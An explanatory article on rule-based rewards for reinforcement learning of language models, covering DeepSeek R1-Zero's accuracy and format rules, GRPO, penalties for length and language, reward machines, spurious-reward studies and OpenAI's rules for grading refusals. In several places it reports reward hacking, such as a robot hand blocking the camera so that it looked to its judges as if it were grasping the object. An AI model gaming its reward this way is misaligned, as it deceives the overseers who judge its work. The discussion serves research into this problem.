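# Rule-based reward models: explicit rules and programmatic penalties in place of learned rewards

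## What is a rule-based reward, and what does it replace?

A rule-based reward is a score based on explicit written rules, such as "the final answer matches the answer key", "the code passes these tests" or "the refusal does not lecture the user". Developers use these scores to train language models by reinforcement learning. The rules replace, or work alongside, a learned reward model, which is a neural network trained on human judgements to predict which of two responses people would prefer. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on written rules in 2023. Then, starting with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, rules that a program can check became a main training signal for "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

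### How a score trains a model

Reinforcement learning of a language model fits in one sentence: a developer puts the question "What is the sum of all prime numbers less than 20?" to the model sixteen times, gives 1 point to each response that ends in 77 and 0 to the rest, and adjusts the model's weights so that the responses that scored become likelier. The cycle then runs over thousands of other prompts, and often over the same prompts again. (The question is an example that Lambert gives in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the subject.)

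Training adjusts the model, called the policy π, to maximize the average reward r(x, y), where x is a prompt and y is a response that π produces. The algorithm receives only the number r, so it runs the same way whether that number comes from a string comparison, a neural network or a person.

In classic textbook problems, a rule determines the reward. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that earns 1 point whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F, and nothing otherwise. That rule is easy to write and matches almost exactly what the room's owner wants, but most goals are harder to write down.

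### Why developers began to learn the reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked how to train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct one. A designer can write a simple approximation, but the robot will often maximise it without doing what the designer intended. The difficulty of stating a goal precisely enough for a machine to optimise is called the specification problem.

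People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define, so the researchers showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which clip was better. They fitted a neural network to the answers and trained the agent on the network's scores, collecting new comparisons as the agent improved. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took people less than an hour to make.

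The team also tried the old way. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), they spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and ended with this:

backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

(The names loosely translate the variables in the code.) The robot learned to flip, but much less elegantly. Anyone can read the formula and see what earns points, but no term in it measures whether a flip looks right, and it is hard to see how to write one.

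The problem is worse with language. Researchers had been training translation and summarisation systems on automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text written by a person, so a good summary in different words scores badly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied learned rewards to language models for tasks like these, where "programmatic reward functions are poor proxies for our true goals". When the aim was a positive tone, people preferred the story continuations of a model trained with 5,000 human choices over those of the original model 88% of the time. When the aim was vivid description, they did so 86% of the time.

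This approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became the standard way to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still introduces it as the method that replaces hand-written reward functions with learned preference models. Rule-based rewards therefore partly return to the hand-written rewards that the field had set aside.

### What a learned reward model computes

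A learned reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and a response. The trainers need numbers but the data consist of choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If response A scores d points more than response B, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

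P = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win.

The trainers fit the network by minimising −log P for the response that a person chose in each pair. If the network already scores the chosen response 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen response 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the update moves the scores towards the person's choice. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change any prediction. A score of 3 from a learned reward model therefore has no meaning by itself, whereas a 1 from the prime-number rule means that the answer was 77.

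Human verdicts are also noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another about 60% of the time when picking the best of four texts, compared with the 25% expected by chance. They agreed with their hired labellers 38% of the time on tone and 46% on one of the summarisation tasks. The network has to learn whatever pattern exists in these labels, and nobody writes that pattern down.

### The KL penalty

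The network has also seen only certain kinds of text. Its comparisons typically come from responses that the starting model produced, and its scores for very different text are guesses. Reinforcement learning will find the guesses that happen to be high. To hold the policy back, Ziegler and colleagues trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

Here ρ is the model before reinforcement learning, π is the policy, and π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y after prompt x. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to produce some response, the logarithm is about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 that response loses about 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another and gives the KL penalty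 its name. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

In that experiment, the penalty also kept the text coherent and on topic by keeping the model close to the original. The reward did not cover this part of the goal because the labellers judged only style.

### When the score and the aim come apart

Suppose the manager of a telephone helpdesk wants callers' problems solved but cannot easily measure that, so she pays her staff by the number of calls they finish. The number of calls is a proxy, a quantity she rewards in place of her real aim. At first the bonus helps, because people stop chatting. Then some of them find that the quickest way to finish a difficult call is to hang up. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that does not serve the aim behind it. If the manager raises the bonus further, the number of finished calls keeps rising while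 the number of solved problems falls. Optimising a proxy so hard that true quality falls is called over-optimisation, or Goodharting, after the economist Charles Goodhart. People usually quote his law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. Over-optimised behaviour carries over to new examples, so the helpdesk staff would hang up on new callers too. Lambert explains that the policy does get better at the proxy, and the problem is the metric.

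Learned rewards can suffer from this as much as written ones. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and volleyed indefinitely. In another of the team's experiments, described by OpenAI, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera. This made it look as if it was holding the object to the human judges, who were part of the proxy. Later researchers measured how true quality first rises and then falls as a policy moves away from its starting point.

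### Two kinds of rule

A reward is rule-based when the score given during training comes from applying a rule that a person can read. Either a program or a language model can apply the rule.

A program that checks a rule is called a verifier. For the prime-number question, a line of code finds the final answer in the response (by convention the model puts it in a marked box), compares it with 77, and returns 1 or 0. For a request to write a function, the verifier runs the model's code against known cases. In Lambert's example, a Fibonacci function must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Some developers give the point only if every test passes, and others give credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. DeepSeek trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, using only rules for correct answers and correct format. Rules can also subtract points, for instance when a response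 is too long.

Many rules are easy to state but can't be checked by a simple program, such as a rule that refusals must not be judgmental. For these, developers use a grader, a language model that reads the response and the written rule and reports whether the response complies. OpenAI did this for refusals, and *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that splits the policy into yes-or-no propositions and adds the result to a learned reward. Graders can also apply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. One criterion is that the response names exactly five artefacts, which a program could nearly check. Another is that it uses language that "stimulates curiosity", which depends mostly on the grader's judgment.

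A method can use written principles and still rely on a learned reward. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a language model uses a written principle to choose between two responses, and the trainers then fit an ordinary reward model to its choices. This reward model gives the score during training, so any part of the principles it failed to learn does not affect the score.

### One name for different things

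The original papers use the terminology inconsistently, which can confuse readers. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI uses "rule-based reward models" for a set of classifiers, each of which is GPT-4 itself, a large neural network, given written instructions. The classifier receives the policy's output, optionally the prompt, and a set of rules in multiple-choice form, and sorts the output into a category: a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style such as rambling, disallowed content, or a safe answer that is not a refusal. OpenAI could then reward refusals of harmful requests and answers to requests known to be safe.

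DeepSeek uses a similar term, "rule-based RM", for a program with no neural network. The program checks a boxed answer, or compiles code and runs the tests. A claim about the reliability of "rule-based reward models" may therefore be true of DeepSeek's kind but not OpenAI's.

Surveys add to the confusion by using "reward model" differently. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on networks with trained parameters that stand in for human preferences. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) defines the term broadly enough to include hand-written rules, which it classes as "model-free" rewards, but then uses "reward model" for the trained kind by default. The meaning of "verifier" also varies, and some papers use it for a language model that judges responses, which is a grader in the sense above.

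### What people claim for rules, and against them

Developers who favour rules argue that they are easier to audit than learned rewards. Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisation models on 60,000 human choices, and the models mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, but some labellers seem to have looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy. If so, a preference for copying became part of the reward without anyone writing it down. If it had been a written rule, a reviewer could have found and deleted it. Mu and colleagues also claim that their rules give developers more control and are easier to update when a policy changes.

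The second claim is that rules are harder to over-optimise. Lambert calls over-optimisation unavoidable with a learned reward, because the reward is itself only a model, but describes policies as robust to it when a program checks mathematics or code. In line with this, many developers have dropped the KL penalty altogether in long training runs for reasoning. In 2017, however, the complaint was that written rewards were exploitable. Both views can be right if a rule's resistance to over-optimisation depends on how closely it matches what the developer wants. Checking that the answer is 77 is a very close match, whereas word overlap is a poor measure of a good summary.

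One objection to rules is that they are too rigid for behaviour that calls for nuance. For example, there is no answer key for whether a model's explanation of opportunity cost is clear. Wu acknowledges that rewards without a trained model are simpler and usually more stable, but finds them tied to particular tasks and hard to reuse. The objection applies most strongly to verifiers. A grader can respond to tone and context, but it puts a neural network back between the written rule and the score, and a policy trained to score well may learn to exploit that network's mistakes too.

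## How does a program turn a rule into a reward or a penalty?

The simplest large example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The Chinese company DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to continue text, and trained it with just two rules, which rewarded correct answers and reasoning placed between the correct tags (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). For an earlier model, the company had combined such rules with a learned reward model, which scored answers to questions that no rule could settle (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

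### R1-Zero, step by step

Every prompt begins with the same short instruction to give the reasoning first and then the answer, each inside its own pair of tags. For a maths question, the final answer also goes in a box so that the program can find it among the dozens of numbers a long solution may contain.

The model writes 16 responses to each question, and a program checks each response for accuracy and format.

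To check accuracy in maths, the reward program has to recognise equivalent answers, because the answer may be an expression or an equation. For example, it should accept 3x − 2 + x² when the answer key has x² + 3x − 2. When DeepSeek later filtered R1-Zero's solutions for reuse, it compared expressions with SymPy, a symbolic algebra library. For a multiple-choice science question, the reward program checks the chosen option. For code, it runs the submission against hidden tests of correctness and speed.

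Contest websites do not publish their tests, so for 7,655 problems from Codeforces and AtCoder, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test inputs, some large enough to make slow code time out. DeepSeek then ran submissions known to be correct to find and remove faulty tests. It kept the tests that failed submissions known to be wrong.

The need for an automatic check also limited the training data. DeepSeek's maths set has 26,000 questions but no proofs, because a program could not easily check whether a proof was correct.

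For format, the program checks that the reasoning is inside its tags. It then adds the two scores with equal weight:

reward = accuracy + format

The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does not use this number directly. It compares each response with the others to the same question. If the rewards in the group are r₁ to r₁₆, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

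Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token (a word or part of a word) in a response gets the same advantage, so if a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistaken step, training reinforces that step as much as the correct ones. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

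DeepSeek ran this loop for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American high-school competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. The responses also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Neither rule directly rewards length or self-checking, so both presumably increased because responses that had them were right more often.

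These scores were remarkable in January 2025. The best models now solve nearly every AIME problem, and developers compare them on much harder mathematics.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of replications, lists the reward terms each project used. The most common pair is accuracy and format. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B-RL-Zero used accuracy alone, and Light-R1 combined accuracy with length.

### Weights and gates

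Suppose the model writes only four responses, and that each rule is worth 1 point:

- A is right and has the tags, so it earns 2.
- B is right but has no tags, so it earns 1.
- C is wrong but has the tags, so it earns 1.
- D is wrong and has no tags, so it earns 0.

The mean is 1. The squared distances from the mean are 1, 0, 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is √(2/4), or about 0.71. (This divides by the size of the group, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does in its analysis of GRPO.) The advantages are therefore about 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The right answer without tags and the wrong answer with them both have an advantage of 0, so the update neither encourages nor discourages them.

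A developer who cares more about mathematics than tags can change this in two ways. One is to give format a smaller weight. The other is a gate, which means that one rule must hold before another pays. Here are the advantages under four versions of the reward:

| Reward | A: right, tags | B: right, no tags | C: wrong, tags | D: wrong, no tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 1, format 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
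| Accuracy 1, format 0.1 | 1.09 | 0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
| Format point only if the answer is right | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| One point, only if both rules hold | 1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The last version penalizes a correct solution with a missing tag as much as a wrong solution. This could be a bad choice early in training, when the model rarely produces the tags and would get almost no credit for good mathematics.

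Giving the format rule a small weight limits its influence less than it appears to. Suppose all four responses to a hard question are wrong, but three have the required tags. If format is worth 1 point, the advantages are 0.58 for those three and −1.73 for the fourth. If format is worth 0.1, the advantages are the same, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also ten times smaller. On such questions, the format rule determines the whole update, whatever its weight. Rewarding format only when the answer is right avoids this, since all four responses then get 0.

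Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that a small model focused too much on format, the easier rule. They trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on grade-school word problems, using the usual sum of correctness and format as the reward, and it reached 52.1% accuracy. When they added a term that steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward, accuracy rose to 56.2%, and the model followed the format slightly less well. They count the excessive focus on format as a kind of reward hacking, even though neither rule could be hacked by itself. Their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the effect I just described for hard questions was not involved. The experiment shows that an easy rule can crowd out a hard one, but they did not vary the weights,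 so it doesn't show which weight would have fixed the problem.

### Penalties for language, length and repetition

R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of reasoning. When DeepSeek trained its successor, R1, it added a term for this:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If English is the target language and 900 of a response's 1,000 words are in English, the response earns 0.9. A penalty of 0.1 would have the same effect, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant added to every reward in the group.

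DeepSeek tested the term by training a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the term, but language consistency stayed stable with it. Adding the term left maths scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. DeepSeek kept it anyway because people find the output easier to read. The formula gives one point for the right answer and up to one point for staying in one language.

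Length needs more care, since long reasoning helps on hard problems and wastes computation on easy ones. DAPO, an open-source training system that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, sets a soft limit of 16,384 tokens and a hard limit of 20,480:

- up to 16,384 tokens: 0
- from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens: (16,384 − length) / 4,096
- above 20,480 tokens: −1

A response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. The penalty grows gradually with length because, under a sudden cut-off, a sound solution that ran slightly over the limit would be scored as a complete failure.

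Kimi k1.5, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a penalty that compares lengths within a group instead. For each response, the program computes

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

where "shortest" and "longest" are the lengths of the extreme responses to the same question. A correct response gets λ, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response gets λ or 0, whichever is lower. Without that gate, a model could collect half a point by giving a short wrong answer. Because the comparison is relative, a response of 10,000 tokens loses nothing on a problem where the others needed 20,000.

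The reward used to train Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning (2025) favors shorter correct answers but longer wrong ones. A correct answer earns up to 1 point, falling towards 0.5 as its length nears the limit. A wrong answer loses 1 point if it is short and half a point if it is longer, which encourages the model to think longer about problems it gets wrong.

Phi-4-reasoning also has a repetition penalty, since models trained on long reasoning can get stuck in loops. A basic version counts sequences of n words:

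repetition penalty = −w × (1 − different sequences / all sequences)

"The cat sat the cat sat" contains four three-word sequences, one of which is a repeat, so the penalty is 0.25w. But a careful solution to an equation also repeats itself, because each line copies most of the previous one. Microsoft's version therefore checks for five-word sequences that recur many times, and its weight is only an eighth of the accuracy term's.

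### R1's mixed reward

R1 was meant to be a general assistant, and no program can check whether a short story is good. In the last stage of training, *DeepSeek-R1* combines rules with learned rewards:

reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

reasoning reward = accuracy + format

general reward = learned reward model + format

The prompt determines which reward terms apply to a response. The matcher scores answers to maths questions. A reward model for helpfulness, which DeepSeek trained on 66,000 pairs of responses, scores responses to requests for writing advice. Another model, trained on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe, scores responses to prompts from the safety set.

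This stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the learned rewards only in the final 400 because it had found that longer use led to reward hacking. During the stage, the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%, while the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests, rose from 62.1% to 87.6%. So the best-known example of rule-based training got much of its quality as an assistant from a stage that included learned rewards.

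### When an added term changes the goal

Format bonuses and length penalties are extra terms added to the reward for what the developer mainly wants. Reinforcement learning has an older theory of when such terms are harmless. Developers often add small intermediate rewards to help a learner that would otherwise rarely reach the goal, a practice called reward shaping, but these rewards can teach the wrong behaviour. In one well-known case from the 1990s, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving towards a goal but did not penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles.

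Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of reward that avoids this. Give every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which could be an estimate of how close it is to the goal. When the learner moves from s to s′, add

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less a reward is worth if it comes one step later. With γ = 1, the extra terms over a whole attempt sum to the last potential minus the first, because every potential in between is added once and subtracted once. For example, moving through situations with potentials 2, 5 and 3 adds 3 and then −2, for a total of 1. A cyclist who circles back to the same situation therefore gains nothing from these terms. If the final situation always has potential 0, the extra terms have the same total for every attempt from the same start, so they can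 speed up learning but cannot make one strategy better than another.

The three also proved that any added term without this form changes the best policy in at least one task.

A format bonus does not have this form, because two responses to the same prompt start from the same place but only one ends with an extra point. Neither does a length penalty. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and a model could get 60% of its answers right with long reasoning that is penalised 0.3 points on average, or 50% right with short reasoning that is not penalised. Long reasoning scores higher on accuracy alone, but after the penalty it averages 0.3 points, compared with 0.5 for short reasoning.

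That may be what the developer wants, since computation costs money. The theorem implies that such a term is part of the goal and not just a hint about how to reach it, so its weight needs the same justification as any other statement of what the model should do. If a model can always be both right and correctly formatted, the format bonus does no harm, because the response with the highest total reward is also correct. The bonus causes problems when training still has to favor one improvement over another.

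Potential-based terms would also have no effect in R1-Zero's set-up. GRPO gives each response a single total reward, and these terms add the same amount to every response to a prompt, so they cancel out when GRPO subtracts the mean reward for that prompt. They are useful only to an algorithm that gives credit for individual steps.

### Rules about a sequence of events

The rules so far apply to a finished response, but some rules concern the order of events. For example, a company might want a coding agent to submit its work only if the tests have passed since the last change to the code. The final code does not show whether the agent complied, because an agent that skipped the tests can submit the same files as one that ran them.

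Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines for such cases in 2018. A reward machine is a small diagram of states. Events move it from one state to another, and each move has a reward. Two working states are enough here:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untested | Tests pass | Tested | 0 |
| Tested | Code changes | Untested | 0 |
| Untested | Agent submits | End | 0 |
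| Tested | Agent submits | End | 1 |

The state stores the one fact about the past that the rule depends on. The agent can receive the state along with the code, so it can learn what to do in each case. Anyone can read the rule from the table.

The table also shows why a developer would use potentials. An untrained agent may rarely submit in the right state, so a developer might add half a point each time the tests pass. The agent could then collect points forever by changing a line, testing, changing it back and testing again. If instead the "tested" state has a potential of 0.5 and the others 0, passing the tests still adds half a point, but the next change to the code takes it away. Submitting from the tested state then adds 0.5, for a total of 1, the same as without potentials.

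### A higher score may not come from the rule

It is tempting to conclude from R1-Zero's rise on AIME that the accuracy rule taught the model mathematics. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, showed that such a conclusion needs more evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba that many researchers use, with GRPO and five different rewards. They then measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it had started at 49.4%:

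| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is correct | 29.1 |
| 1 if it matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| 1 if it matches a chosen incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| 1 or 0 at random | 21.4 |
| 1 if the response contains a non-empty box | 13.8 |

Assigning rewards by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. It did little for models from other families, such as Llama and OLMo, and made some of them worse.

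Shao and colleagues base their explanation on a habit of this particular model. In 65% of its responses, it wrote Python code and then made up the output, since it could not run anything. Yet these responses were much more accurate than its others. Under the random reward, the share with code rose to over 95%. They got a large part of the benefit without training by making the model start with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its accuracy by 15 points. The same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. With true rewards, the use of code also rose at first but later declined as the model got better at reasoning in words, which suggests that it was learning more than to write code.

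They also tested this account with a compound reward, given only if a response met the original condition and did not contain the word "python". Rewarding boxed answers then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while rewarding correct answers still helped. Rewarding incorrect answers also still helped on MATH-500, so code cannot fully explain the gains.

Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a safety limit in GRPO, to explain why random rewards favour some habits even though their average advantage is zero and their effects should cancel out. Within one round of training, a token gets no extra credit once its probability has grown by more than a set fraction. With a limit of 20%, a token at 50% can gain 10 percentage points, while a token at 1% can gain only 0.2. Random rewards would then tend to strengthen what the model already does often. When the researchers switched clipping off, some runs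 improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

Later researchers disagree about the cause. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the model had already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the model, its rate fell to zero. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards gave steady gains, random rewards made training unstable without reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. They also found that much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model adjusting to the prompt format, because before training it had scored far better without the chat template.

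Memorisation does not seem to explain everything, however, because Chen and colleagues also got gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They calculated that the clipping effect is too small for a model to learn anything useful from it, though it does make the model's responses less varied. Their own explanation is that a strong model gives few wrong answers, so random rewards seldom go to wrong answers and do less harm.

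Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found a problem with that account too. They compared two versions of the same OLMo model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from shortly after it began training on more specialised data. Both learned from the same stored responses with the same random rewards, so the rewards happened to favour the same answers for both. When the responses came from the later version, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. The test problems were synthetic, so leaked answers are an unlikely cause. Gains varied enormously between runs, with one run going from 13.5% to 80%, so a single impressive run with random rewards is weak evidence of anything.

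In another experiment, the training questions were random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real questions. Without the instruction, the score barely changed. I find this the clearest sign that training can bring out an ability the model already has, even when the reward gives no information about which answers are right.

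*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this work, considers the cause still open, partly because the experiments used different prompts, models and clipping settings. The practical advice is less controversial. To find out whether a rule taught a model something, a developer should train a second copy with random rewards, repeat both runs several times, try more than one family of models and test on questions written after the models' training data ended.

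R1-Zero passes the last of these checks. It scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national high-school olympiad, which took place after its base model's training data ended, so it had not just memorised the answers. It is harder to say how much of that ability the rules created. DeepSeek concludes that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computation bring it out.

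## How is a written refusal policy turned into a reward, and did it beat human ratings?

No simple program can judge a refusal, so developers need people or a language model to apply the rules. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model on human ratings and another on a written policy that a language model applied. The model trained with rules refused far fewer harmless requests than the one trained on human ratings, but gave more unsafe answers.

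### Sparrow and GPT-4

In an earlier experiment, described in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that looks up and gives information. Human raters talked to Sparrow, sometimes trying to make it break a particular rule, and then reported whether it had. The team used these reports to train a rule model, a neural network that reads a conversation and a rule and predicts whether the chatbot broke that rule. Sparrow's reward was the score from an ordinary learned reward model plus the rule model's average score over the rules.

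Asking about each rule separately let the team collect more targeted judgements and build a more efficient rule model. When people tried to provoke the finished Sparrow into breaking a rule, it did so 8% of the time. But the method required more than 14,000 conversations labelled by humans, and the rules affected training only as far as the network had learned them.

For GPT-4, OpenAI replaced the raters with GPT-4 itself. The four categories described earlier, from a well-phrased refusal to a safe answer, are a simplification. An example prompt in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* contains three questions for the classifier (is this a refusal, does it give reasons, does it contain harmful content), followed by eighteen options, lettered A to R. A plain refusal, option A, may contain only an apology that starts with "I" and a statement of inability. It must not use "we" or mention safety, laws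 or policies.

OpenAI also wanted GPT-4 to answer harmless requests, such as where to find cheap cigarettes, which an early version had refused. The team had a model rewrite forbidden requests into very similar but acceptable ones, and used the classifier to check that GPT-4 didn't refuse them. Where the learned reward model scored the wrong behaviour higher, OpenAI rewrote some of that model's training data and computed weights for the rules that would outweigh its score, but the report does not explain how.

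At launch, GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. That drop reflects every difference between the two models, including new demonstrations and a different base model, so it is weak evidence of how much the rules contributed.

### What the policy specifies

Mu and colleagues describe the whole method. It starts with two written policies. The content policy sorts requests into categories, and the behaviour policy says how the model should respond to each category. Their example covers erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm, with three types of response:

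- A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help.
- A soft refusal is for people who may be in danger of harming themselves. It acknowledges how the person feels and gently encourages them to seek help, but gives no methods.
- To comply is to answer the request as helpfully as possible.

Some categories mark the limit of what the model should refuse. For example, it should give a hard refusal to a request for malware but answer a request to summarise a news report about a crime.

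The researchers then broke the desired behaviour into 21 yes-or-no propositions, because language models were better at narrow questions, such as whether a text contains an apology, than at rating a response against a long policy. A broad principle, such as Constitutional AI's instruction to choose the less harmful response, would also have left the definition of harm to the model.

The same proposition can be good in one type of response and bad in another:

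| Proposition | Hard refusal | Soft refusal | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that it can't help | Required | Desired | No class |
| Encourages professional help | Undesired | Required | No class |
| Judges the user | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | No class |
| Answers the request in full | Unacceptable | Not used | Desired |
| Refers to a safety policy | Undesired | Undesired | Undesired |
| Contains disallowed content | Disallowed | Disallowed | Disallowed |

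("No class" means that the proposition still affects the reward directly, through its own weight.)

Writing the propositions down let the team decide questions that raters had decided for themselves. In one experiment, when people were considering self-harm, some raters had favoured responses that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other countries. Under the written rules for soft refusals, the response should not list any resources.

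### From yes-or-no answers to a reward

For each proposition, a grader model reads the response, an extract from the policy and a few worked examples, then answers yes or no. The proposition's value comes from the probabilities the grader assigns to the two words. If "yes" gets 90% and "no" gets 10%, the value is 0.9, so a doubtful case counts for less than a clear one. The researchers chose a grader trained only to be helpful because it labelled disallowed content more precisely.

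The program then combines the propositions into five classes:

- ideal
- minimum acceptable style, which means the right behaviour with small flaws
- unacceptable, which means the wrong behaviour but no disallowed content
- illogical, which means that the response does not follow from the conversation
- disallowed

The method multiplies the probabilities of the relevant propositions to get a score for each class, then rescales the five scores to sum to 1. For example, if the scores are 0.60, 0.15, 0.05, 0 and 0, the response is rated 75% ideal, 19% acceptable and 6% unacceptable.

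The propositions and classes together give 20 numbers for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for a request that the model should answer. These numbers are the features, written φ. Each has a weight w, and the reward is

total reward = helpful-only score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpful-only score comes from a learned reward model. Its training data contained no unsafe requests, and raters compared responses only for helpfulness, so the model was not trained to prefer refusals. In tests on requests that called for a refusal, its scores did not separate ideal refusals from bad refusals or from disallowed content.

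### Fitting the weights

The weights have to be large enough to correct the learned reward model. To find them, the team needed responses in a known order of quality, so a language model wrote four for each prompt. For a request that called for a hard refusal, these could be one ideal refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults and one response with disallowed content. The policy determines their order, so nobody had to rate them. The grader and other automatic filters checked that each response had the intended traits, and the model wrote a new one if any were missing. Automating the checks saves labour, but a mistake the grader makes consistently can get into both the fitting data and the reward.

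The weights then minimise a hinge loss over pairs of responses to the same prompt:

loss = average of max(0, 1 + total of the worse response − total of the better response)

A pair adds nothing to the loss once the better response leads by at least 1 point.

Suppose a user asks for something that the model should refuse, and the helpful-only model likes the three possible responses in exactly the wrong order. To keep the example small, suppose also that only the class weights matter, that the grader is certain, and that a judgmental refusal belongs to a middle class with a weight of 1/3:

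| Response | Helpful-only score | Class weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content | 2.0 | −1 | 1.0 |
| Judgmental refusal | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.83 |
| Ideal refusal | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 |

The order is now right, but two of the margins are still below 1. The ideal refusal scores 0.37 above the judgmental one, for a loss of 0.63, and the judgmental refusal scores 0.83 above the disallowed content, for a loss of 0.17. So the fitting procedure keeps moving the weights further apart. Doubling all three weights would give totals of 0 for the disallowed content, 2.17 for the judgmental refusal and 3.2 for the ideal one, and the loss would be zero.

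The result also depends on how the researchers classify a fault. Their simplified illustration, like the example here, puts judgmental refusals in the middle class, but their full scheme classifies them as unacceptable. If the unacceptable class had a weight of −1/3, which they tried in one experiment, the judgmental refusal would total only 1.17. The ideal refusal would then be far enough ahead, and the remaining loss would come from the small gap between the judgmental refusal and the disallowed content.

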